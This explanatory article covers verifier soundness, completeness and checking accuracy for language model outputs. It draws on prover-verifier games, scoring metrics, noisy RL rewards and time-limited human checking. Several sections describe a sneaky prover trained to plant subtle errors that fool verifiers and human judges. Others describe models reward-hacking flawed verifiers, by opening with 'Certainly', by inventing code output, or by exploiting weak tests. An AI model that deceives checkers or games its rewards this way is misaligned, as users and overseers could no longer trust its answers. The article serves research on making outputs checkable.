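# Measuring checkability: verifier soundness, completeness and checking accuracy

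## What does it mean for an answer to be checkable?

An answer is checkable when a judge who could not have produced it can still tell whether it is right. In AI research, a large language model usually writes the answer and some supporting reasoning, such as a derivation or commented code. This model is the prover. The judge, which may be a smaller model or a person, is the verifier. It reads what the prover wrote and accepts or rejects it. To score the verifier, researchers need the ground truth, an independent record of the correct answers that the verifier does not see.

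Interest in checkability grew as models began to produce arguments that their users could not have worked out themselves. A user who cannot redo the work has to rely on checking it, but the verifier may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

A school problem shows the parts. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The ground truth is 45. Several machine-written solutions appear in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of an experiment described below. One of them multiplies 3 by 3 to get Shawna's age, multiplies the resulting 9 by 5, and arrives at 45. Another comes from a model under instruction to mislead. It restates the problem correctly, then computes Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both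 multiplications are right. The only error is a factor taken from the wrong sentence of the problem, and a reader who checks the arithmetic alone will miss it. (A misleading solution from an earlier stage of training was cruder, with 5 × 9 = 36.)

A verifier that accepts 45 and rejects 75 is correct on this problem. Checkability requires that, on every problem, the verifier accept correct solutions and reject any wrong solution a prover might write.

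### Completeness and soundness in interactive proofs

The two halves of that property have names from computational complexity theory. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes a prover with unlimited computing power that exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier is limited to a modest (polynomial) running time. Completeness means that if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability close to 0, whatever machine acts as the prover. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program, but it does need to trust that its own coin tosses are random.

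One of their examples shows how a weak verifier can catch a powerful prover making a false claim. The prover claims that a number *y* is not a square in arithmetic modulo *x*, which the verifier has no fast way to check. The verifier picks a random number, squares it, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply the square by *y*. It sends the result and asks the prover which way the coin fell. If *y* is not a square, multiplying by it turns a square into a non-square, and a powerful prover can always tell. If *y* is a square, both cases give random squares with the same distribution, so the prover can only guess. The prover gets away with a false claim over *n* such challenges with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

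Modern definitions state how much error each condition permits. The definition in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) requires the verifier to accept a true statement with probability at least 1 − ε_c and, for any prover, to reject a false one with probability at least 1 − ε_s, where ε_c + ε_s < 1. This bound rules out a verifier that ignores the proof and accepts at random with fixed probability *p*, because its error rates, 1 − *p* on true statements and *p* on false ones, add up to exactly 1. A verifier can trivially meet either condition alone, by rejecting every statement to be sound or accepting every statement to be complete.

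People design the algorithms that serve as classical verifiers. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn such a protocol by playing against each other. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. One task was to name the colour of a plus-shaped pattern in a small image. The verifier could process only part of the image, and the prover's message suggested where to look. Their definitions keep the classical asymmetry. Completeness requires only that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes", while soundness requires that no prover can convince it of a false one.

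### The definitions for language models

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that solve mathematical word problems. The prover proposes a numerical answer with a worked solution and the verifier judges that proposal, whereas the verifier of Anil and colleagues classified the problem itself as a "yes" or a "no".

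Let *x* be a problem from the set *X* of all problems in the domain, and let *y*(*x*) be its one known true answer. A solution *z* consists of the reasoning and a final answer. The function correct(*x*, *z*) equals 1 if the final answer in *z* matches *y*(*x*), and 0 otherwise. The prover π belongs to a family of models *H* and writes the solution π(*x*) for problem *x*. The verifier *v* gives each solution a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The prover is checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold.

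> Completeness: for every *x* in *X*, correct(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.

> Soundness: for every π′ in *H* and every *x* in *X*, if correct(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

In the example, *x* is the question about Shawna's father and *y*(*x*) is 45. Completeness requires the helpful prover to reach 45 and the verifier to give the prover's solution a score of 1. Soundness requires the verifier to give a score of 0 to the solution that ends in 75 and to any other wrong solution that a model in *H* would write. The function correct(*x*, *z*) depends only on the final answer, so a muddled derivation that ends in 45 counts as correct.

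Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept the solutions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to combining these requirements. They treat correctness as a separate property and define completeness as the verifier accepting the prover's answer whenever it is correct. Suppose a prover solves 60 problems out of 100, and the verifier accepts those 60 solutions and none of the other 40. Completeness fails on 40 problems under Kirchner and colleagues' definition but holds under Kim and Lee's, which treats the 40 wrong answers as failures of correctness. The objection seems fair, but it makes little practical difference as long as researchers report the prover's solving rate separately from the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

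The words "for every" in the soundness condition cover both problems and provers, so a verifier is unsound if any model in *H* can get it to accept a single wrong solution to a single problem. That includes a model trained only to fool this verifier. Suppose a verifier catches every error except a number taken from the wrong sentence. It may look nearly perfect on a prover's ordinary mistakes, because that error is rare among them, but a prover trained to mislead could make it on every problem.

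Hammond and Adam-Day describe the same contrast as one between average and worst-case loss. Most machine learning minimises average loss. A code checker trained this way is probably right about the next program, but a prover may still be able to fool it with a particular piece of bad code. Worst-case loss is low only if the checker is hard to fool whatever code it is given.

The classical definition allows any prover, but Kirchner and colleagues deliberately narrowed this to one model family, *H*. They wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training, so the verifier has to withstand only the class of models that people will ask for answers. A soundness claim established for one family may therefore not hold for a stronger model or one trained by other methods. If *H* contained every possible mapping from problems to solutions, the restriction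 would disappear, because for any wrong solution, some member of *H* would produce it.

### Why the exact definitions give way to approximate ones

The exact definitions are a reasonable standard for some verifiers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies them to formal program verifiers such as Verus, which translates a program and its specification into logical conditions and passes these to an automated solver. For a given problem, such a verifier is sound if every program it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts every acceptable program. A single failure on any problem makes it unsound or incomplete overall.

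A neural network that has learned to judge solutions from examples has no such logic behind its verdicts. It picks up regularities that usually go with correctness, and an attacker can look for cases where they don't. Kirchner and colleagues consider a perfectly robust verifier unrealistic, whether it is a model or a person, and point to the long and mostly disappointing search for defences against adversarial inputs in image recognition. Hard questions are another problem. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments as well as miss bad ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers collapsed, and the paper's verifier fell nearly to chance level.

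A classical verifier carries out each check exactly as written, but a person does not. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds its theory around this difference. A reader can easily compare two entries in a schedule, but verifying a long proof in one pass may take more attention, knowledge or time than they have, even where an algorithm could do the same check with little computation.

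Kirchner and colleagues therefore study relaxed versions of both properties, without fixed thresholds. For completeness, the helpful prover should solve a large share of problems from the distribution of interest, and the verifier should accept a large share of its correct solutions. For soundness, the verifier should accept few wrong solutions from provers that have had limited training to deceive it.

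The difference between exact and relaxed soundness is easy to miss when both are called soundness. Exact soundness means that the verifier accepts no wrong solution, while relaxed soundness means only that it accepted few of the wrong solutions that a particular attacker found with a particular amount of effort. A weak attacker makes any verifier look sound. The paper therefore ranks verifiers under several attacks without certifying any of them, and it acknowledges that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all the deceptive provers in a family.

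### The training experiment of Kirchner and colleagues

The experiment used grade-school word problems from the public GSM8K dataset and 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. The researchers randomly split the training problems in half, one half for the prover and the other for the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same problem. A computer algebra program compared final answers with the correct ones.

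The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family and had light additional training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. In the main pairing, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. In other runs, this ratio ranged from one ten-thousandth to one.

A single model played both the helpful prover and the sneaky prover, and the prompt specified which role to take. The helpful prover had to explain a correct solution step by step. The sneaky prover received an extra instruction to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. The sneaky prover produced the 75 in the example above.

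Training ran in rounds of two phases. In the verifier phase, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. The solutions came from the untrained prover in the first round, and partly from the provers of earlier rounds after that. They always included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The score is an unbounded number centred on zero rather than the 0-to-1 estimate in the formal definition, so turning it into a verdict requires choosing a cut-off.

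In the prover phase, reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for solutions that fit its role and convinced the current verifier. The version that worked best for legibility takes the verifier's score for each solution and subtracts the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average earns that difference if its correctness fits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. For example, if the solution ending in 75 scores 0.8 above its batch average, the sneaky prover earns +0.8, while the helpful prover would earn −0.8. If it scored below average, either prover would earn −1.

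Both models went back to their initial weights at the start of every round, and only the verifier's training data changed. Wrong solutions that fooled the verifier in one round became labelled examples in the next, so the sneaky prover had to find new tricks. In the main runs, the researchers stopped a round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In some other runs, they trained for a fixed number of steps. For comparison, they also trained a prover on correctness alone. They then tested the verifiers against newly trained attackers and had contractors judge solutions under a 45-second limit.

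By the paper's theorem, if *H* is the set of all deterministic mappings from problems to solutions, the exact properties hold if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. Real language models sample their text at random and cover only part of that set, and training may not find the equilibrium, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results. The experiment also provides limited evidence about other settings, because it used one dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions and had a known answer for every training problem.

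### Checkability, explainability and faithfulness

The paper's title uses the term "legibility", which is broader and vaguer than checkability and refers to how easily a reader can follow an output and spot its errors. Kirchner and colleagues treat checkability as one way to make legibility measurable and accept that it may not capture everything people mean by the word. They also distinguish checkability from explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned, whether well or badly. A full account of how a network arrived at 75 would explain the error without making the answer any more acceptable. A reader can confirm the answer 45 from a clean derivation, which need not reveal anything about the network.

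Faithfulness is the narrower question of whether the written reasoning actually led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines an output as faithful if the question influences the answer through the written steps. In an unfaithful output, the question also influences the answer directly, and the steps may have no effect on it. For example, a model might recall or guess 45 directly from the question about Shawna's father and add the two multiplications afterwards. A verifier could check those steps just as well. If a model actually used the wrong factor and followed it through to 75, its written reasoning would be faithful but incorrect.

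Experimental evidence supports keeping the two apart. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point in the text and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two self-checking remarks read as about equally important, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When language models tried to identify the influential steps from the text, the best one without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed on the main test problems. Models trained for the task reached roughly half the maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20% of it on solutions with right ones. These figures come from a small open model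 working on mathematics, and larger systems may differ. They also concern which steps mattered to the model, and a reader can misjudge that while correctly judging whether every step is valid.

The properties are separate but related. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model only for faithfulness also made its reasoning more legible, raising another language model's legibility ratings by 1.5 points on average.

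Checkability without faithfulness can be enough for someone who only needs to know whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". The user tests the content of the argument and assumes nothing about where it came from. Someone who wants to know what a model is aiming at, or whether it is hiding something, also needs faithfulness, which a checkable proof does not provide.

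Kim and Lee build the separation into their system. They train one model, the solver, only for correct answers, and a second model rewrites its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. They call the second model "faithful" when it keeps the solver's final answer, which it did on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems. The second model can be faithful in this sense even if the text it gives the verifier reaches the answer by a route the solver never took.

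## Which numbers describe a verifier, and what does each hide?

When completeness and soundness are matters of degree, measuring them requires counting the verifier's decisions. Most of the scores in use come from a two-by-two table that counts how many correct and wrong answers the verifier accepts and rejects. Suppose a prover gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

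| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The true acceptance rate is 720/800, or 0.90, and the false acceptance rate is 20/200, or 0.10. Each rate uses a single row, so neither depends on how many of the prover's answers were correct. Statisticians call the true acceptance rate "sensitivity" or "recall", and one minus the false acceptance rate "specificity". Papers on monitoring often treat a flagged error as the "positive" case, so their "true positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that the monitor catches.

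Neither rate is worth much alone. A verifier that accepts everything scores 1 on both, so it is perfectly complete in Kim and Lee's sense and wholly unsound. A monitor that flags nearly everything fails in the opposite direction. Several scores combine the cells of the table into one number:

> Youden's index: *J* = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

> Balanced accuracy = (true acceptance rate + 1 − false acceptance rate) / 2 = (*J* + 1) / 2

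> Precision of acceptance = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted

> Accuracy = (correct answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers

The next table gives their values for the example verifier with a strong and a weak prover, and for a verifier that accepts everything.

| Score | Example verifier, 80% of answers correct | Example verifier, 20% correct | Accepts everything, 80% correct |
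|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Precision of acceptance | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

### Precision and the base rate

Someone who sees only the accepted answers needs to know the precision, which is the share of those answers that are correct. It equals *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate of correct answers, *t* is the true acceptance rate and *f* is the false acceptance rate. If *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.10, precision is 0.72/0.74, or about 97%, when 80% of the answers are correct. When only 20% are correct, it falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The verifier is the same, but it receives four times as many wrong answers and still accepts a tenth of them. If one answer in a hundred were correct, precision would be about 8%.

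A published precision therefore describes a verifier and a prover together, and it can't be applied to another prover without the base rate. On a single task, precision is also the highest success rate a system can reach by drawing many answers and submitting a random accepted one. This follows from the setting in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

The base rate causes a second problem when researchers use a model as a judge to estimate how often another model is right. The simplest estimate is the share of answers that the judge accepts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the expected value of that share as *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. The example verifier would accept 74% of the strong prover's answers and 26% of the weak prover's, so it understates the strong prover's accuracy and overstates the weak prover's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025)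 points out that if a judge accepts everything, the estimate is 100% regardless of how often the other model is right.

Solving the formula for *b* gives (accepted share − *f*)/*J*. For the strong prover, this is (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.80, the true value. This correction requires good estimates of both rates, from labelled answers similar to the ones under test. As *J* approaches zero, small errors in the accepted share cause large errors in the estimate of *b*.

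### Completeness as a product

Completeness, as Kirchner and colleagues use the term, requires an answer to be both correct and accepted. The completeness rate is the share of the prover's answers that are correct multiplied by the verifier's true acceptance rate. If 80% of the prover's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, completeness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which corresponds to the 720 answers in the first cell of the table.

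Other combinations give the same figure. A prover that is right 72% of the time and always accepted when right also scores 0.72, and it needs to get better at mathematics. If a prover is right 90% of the time but accepted in only 80% of those cases, the score is again 0.72, but the solutions need to be clearer or the verifier needs to be better. The product alone doesn't show which of these changes is needed.

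Training can also raise one factor at the expense of the other. In the original prover-verifier game, the trained prover reached about 60% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee's decoupled game is meant to avoid it by fixing the first factor before working on the second. They freeze the trained solver, then train a second model, the translator, which is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In its sneaky role, the translator receives the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of text. If the solver was wrong, a faithful translation is wrong too, and the verifier should reject it.

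The solver and translators were Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On the test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and its translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That baseline is probably weaker than it needed to be, because it stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, while the decoupled game ran for eight rounds. Its prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

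So translation preserved the first factor. The evidence on the second is thin, because the paper reports average verifier scores during training but no acceptance rates on test problems, and it leaves human evaluation to future work. One of its samples suggests that this gap matters. In the sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The correct solution has become short and tidy, but it omits the addition, which is the one step that separates it from the wrong solution.

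### One score for two kinds of error

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy as the single number for choosing a judge that will be used to compare models. The gap between two models' acceptance rates under a judge is *J* times the gap between their true success rates. With the example verifier, a true gap of 60 points (80% against 20%) becomes a measured gap of 48. A judge with a higher *J* preserves more of the true gap, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as *J*.

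In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a safety rule. A harmless response counts as a correct answer, so a judge should accept it. Judge A accepts 784 of the 917 harmless responses and 20 of the 83 violations, while Judge B accepts 848 harmless responses and 36 violations. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because most of the responses are harmless. A judge that accepted all 1,000 responses would have a higher accuracy than either, 0.92. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75.

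Which judge has the higher precision depends on which verdict counts as positive. B is more precise when it flags a response, since 41% of the responses it flags are real violations, compared with 32% for A. A is more precise when it accepts one, since 97.5% of the responses it accepts are harmless, compared with 95.9% for B.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked a set of models, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy. However, they drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many simulated judges were no better than chance. The advantage may differ among the judges that people actually consider.

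Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which suits comparing models but not every use. A verifier that accepts all correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and so does one that accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The two are very different for someone who will act on accepted answers. If 20% of the answers are correct, the first verifier has a precision of 56% and the second 100%. Any report of balanced accuracy should therefore include the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers.

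### Scores and cut-offs

Many verifiers produce a score instead of a verdict, so their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers depend on the cut-off. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.65, the verifier accepts two of the three correct answers and neither wrong one, so *J* is 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.35, it accepts all the correct answers and one of the wrong ones, and *J* falls to 0.50.

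Plotting the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate at every possible cut-off gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A verifier that guesses at random falls on the diagonal, and *J* is the height of a point above that diagonal. The area under the curve summarises all the cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it. In the small example, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

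The area under the curve is useful for comparing verifiers before anyone has picked a cut-off. But a verifier in use has only one cut-off, and the area also counts parts of the curve that nobody would choose. The area may also mix the ability to detect wrong solutions with the ability to detect hard problems. Most of the pairs it compares are answers to different problems, so a verifier can increase its area just by giving lower scores to answers to hard problems.

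A side experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) has this difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored programs it had written itself, and the area under the curve was 0.617 for separating sound programs from faulty ones that had passed a weak set of tests. For about 85% of the faulty programs, the sample contained no sound program for the same task, so even this modest figure may largely reflect knowledge of which tasks are error-prone.

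### Capping the rejection of correct answers

The choice of cut-off matters most when correct answers are rare and people have to read whatever the verifier accepts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) study this case for mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. If 1% of candidate proofs are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is 99% accurate but useless, because it accepts no valid proofs. Instead of maximising accuracy, they cap the share of valid proofs that the verifier may reject, then maximise the share of invalid ones it rejects.

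Their measure of cost is the number of accepted candidates that an expert must read for each valid one, which is 1 divided by the precision:

> Reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bt*)

With *b* = 0.01, a true acceptance rate of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.10, the expert reads 12 candidates for each valid proof. Halving the false acceptance rate reduces this to 6.5. Raising the true acceptance rate to 1 reduces it only to 10.9, although the verifier then no longer rejects any valid proofs.

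Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other along a fixed curve. To get a better curve, Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, in which a language model first divides a solution into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. A validator then judges 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's rejection score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one proposed error receives. In the comparison method, voting, the model judges 16 times whether the whole solution is valid, and the rejections are counted.

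The researchers used fairly weak models as verifiers to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. In the final column, the validator is also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
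| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions that people would have to review by an average of 46% relative to voting, and by 57% with the trained validator. A cap of zero, which allows no valid solutions to be lost, was harder to meet. Without training, gpt-oss-120b could not reject any invalid Putnam solutions under that cap, but the trained validator rejected 85.8% of them.

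These figures are best cases because the researchers chose each cut-off using the test solutions themselves. The samples are also small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% cap allows only one wrongful rejection, and the 50 valid Putnam solutions allow two. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the cut-off using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify, without the trained validator, then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. For voting, the only cut-off that protected valid solutions well enough rejected nothing.

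The cap keeps completeness high because losing a discovery is the worse mistake here, and an expert will read every accepted proof anyway. If no expert checked the accepted proofs, it would make more sense to cap the false acceptance rate and maximise the true acceptance rate. The wrong solutions in these test sets came from honest attempts, so the rejection rates are weak evidence of how often the verifier would reject wrong solutions from a prover trying to deceive it.

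### What *J* predicts when verdicts become rewards

Verifiers also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A correct answer earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. Subtracting the group's average leaves only the difference between them, *J*.

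Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for *p*, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In its simplest form, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, it reads:

> d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*² (1 − *p*)²

Here *t* is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right-hand side of the equation except *J* is positive, so wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If *J* is exactly zero, the model drifts. A noisy verifier with a positive *J* should slow learning without changing where it ends.

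To test this, the researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | False acceptance rate | Share of correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
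| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction changes at zero, as the equation predicts. However, the two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ, and false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisier runs would eventually have caught up.

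A positive *J* doesn't guarantee that training will succeed either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, which corresponds to a *J* of 0.4. A more basic problem is that real verifiers' mistakes aren't random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model started writing code and inventing the output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

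Such a collapse can happen even if the false acceptance rate is very low at the start, because the rate rises during training as the model finds answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. In another of these experiments, the verifier accepted answers that were only close to the right one, and its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. At that point *J* was close to zero and learning stalled, roughly as the equation predicts. However, a *J* measured before training does not stay valid during it.

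### Good averages and rewarded bugs

Averages can also look harmless throughout training while the verifier keeps rewarding errors on particular problems. Zhang tested this with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per task. The original tests accept some faulty programs, and they accept the same ones every time. Zhang preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and main analysis before the data existed. Two groups of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, differing only in whether the original tests or the extra tests supplied the rewards.

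On tasks held out of training, the runs with stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. This agrees with the theory of Rad and colleagues, since a weak test suite that still separates right from wrong on average has a positive *J*. But training added only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so there was little gain for a bad reward to reduce.

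The share of rewards that went to faulty programs varied widely between tasks. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and marked the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those 77 tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The precision of acceptance was therefore about 54% on the marked tasks and 98% on the rest. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program earned a reward, every rewarded program failed the extra tests.

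The extra tests are sometimes wrong too, so Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them. About 48% (interval 36% to 61%) contained real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests or time limits. The estimate was 69% at first and fell as the audit rules excluded more doubtful cases. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the shares for two other model families were 45% and 63%.

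The bugs seem to have done little damage because training did not make them more common. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewards going to such programs did not grow, even in a follow-up with the two other families that ran twice as long. Larger models or longer training might behave differently, as Egashira and colleagues' results suggest. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the first model's weakly tested runs did end 1.6 points behind, but one of the other families showed the reverse.

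The check before training predicted well where rewards would go wrong. Each task's leakiness score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that later went to programs failing the extra tests. About half of those programs came from 18 of the 250 tasks, a concentration that an average over tasks would hide.

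## How is the accuracy of human checkers under a time limit measured?

The same two-by-two table applies to human verifiers. But people guess when time runs out, get tired, learn with practice and respond to pay, so their acceptance rates depend on the conditions of the test as well as on the solutions.

### The main study of Kirchner and colleagues

Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors to judge solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K test set. Some solutions came from the starting model and some from the model trained only for correctness, after 3,000 and after 7,000 training steps. The rest came from the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game. For each prover and problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution, then dropped problems that yielded only one kind. They assigned solutions at random while giving each contractor a balanced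 mix of correct and incorrect ones from every prover. Guessing therefore gives about 50% accuracy, and ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

After pressing "Start", the contractor saw a problem and a proposed solution and had 45 seconds to click "True" or "False". The contractor was told to judge the whole solution, to be lenient about language, and not to use scratch paper, calculators or other tools. Contractors were also told to guess from what they had read if there wasn't time to read everything.

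In the paper's sample task, a contractor has 45 seconds to check a solution to a problem about the total weight of five animals and their container. The solution reaches the correct total, 260 pounds, but it states that the pink frog "is a green toad" and spreads the final sum over a long chain of half-finished additions. To judge the solution correctly, the contractor must decide that neither oddity matters. The researchers classified solutions by their final answers, so a contractor who rejected a faulty derivation with the right answer would presumably count as mistaken.

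No contractor worked more than four hours, a cap meant to prevent learning and fatigue. Contractors were paid for completing the work and never learned whether their verdicts were right. The study collected 15,983 judgements, about 213 per person, which would take 2.7 hours at the full 45 seconds per judgement. The researchers then excluded four contractors whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

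The paper plots human accuracy and time but doesn't print the values. According to the text, contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate when checking solutions from the model trained only for correctness. That model's solutions first grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

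OpenAI reports that contractors made "nearly twice as many errors" on the highly optimised solutions. That ratio alone doesn't show how much accuracy fell. If errors rose from 10% to nearly 20%, contractors would still be useful checkers, but if they rose from 25% to nearly 50%, contractors would be close to guessing.

People checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, although the helpful prover solved far more problems.

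This comparison is fairly strong evidence, because the same people judged all the provers under the same time limit and in random order. The timing results are weaker, because the plots show the mean time contractors took to label a solution correctly, which seems to leave out the cases where they ran out of time and guessed wrong. If so, the plots understate how long the hardest solutions take.

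### The pilot study of misleading solutions

The main study did not include the sneaky prover. The evidence that its solutions became harder for people to judge comes from an earlier pilot, in which 10 contractors had one minute to judge each solution. The solutions came from the sneaky prover and from another prover trained only to raise the verifier's score. Accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues again give this result only as a plot. Accuracy on the other prover's solutions did not change significantly.

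The paper's abstract reports the pilot's fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions alongside the main study's results, but an appendix describes the pilot as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they judged later solutions after more practice and more tedium. If they grew tired or careless, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions had stayed equally deceptive. If they learned to spot the tricks, the solutions must have become more deceptive than the plot suggests. The data don't show which of these happened, and with only 10 people, a few who lost interest could shift the average.

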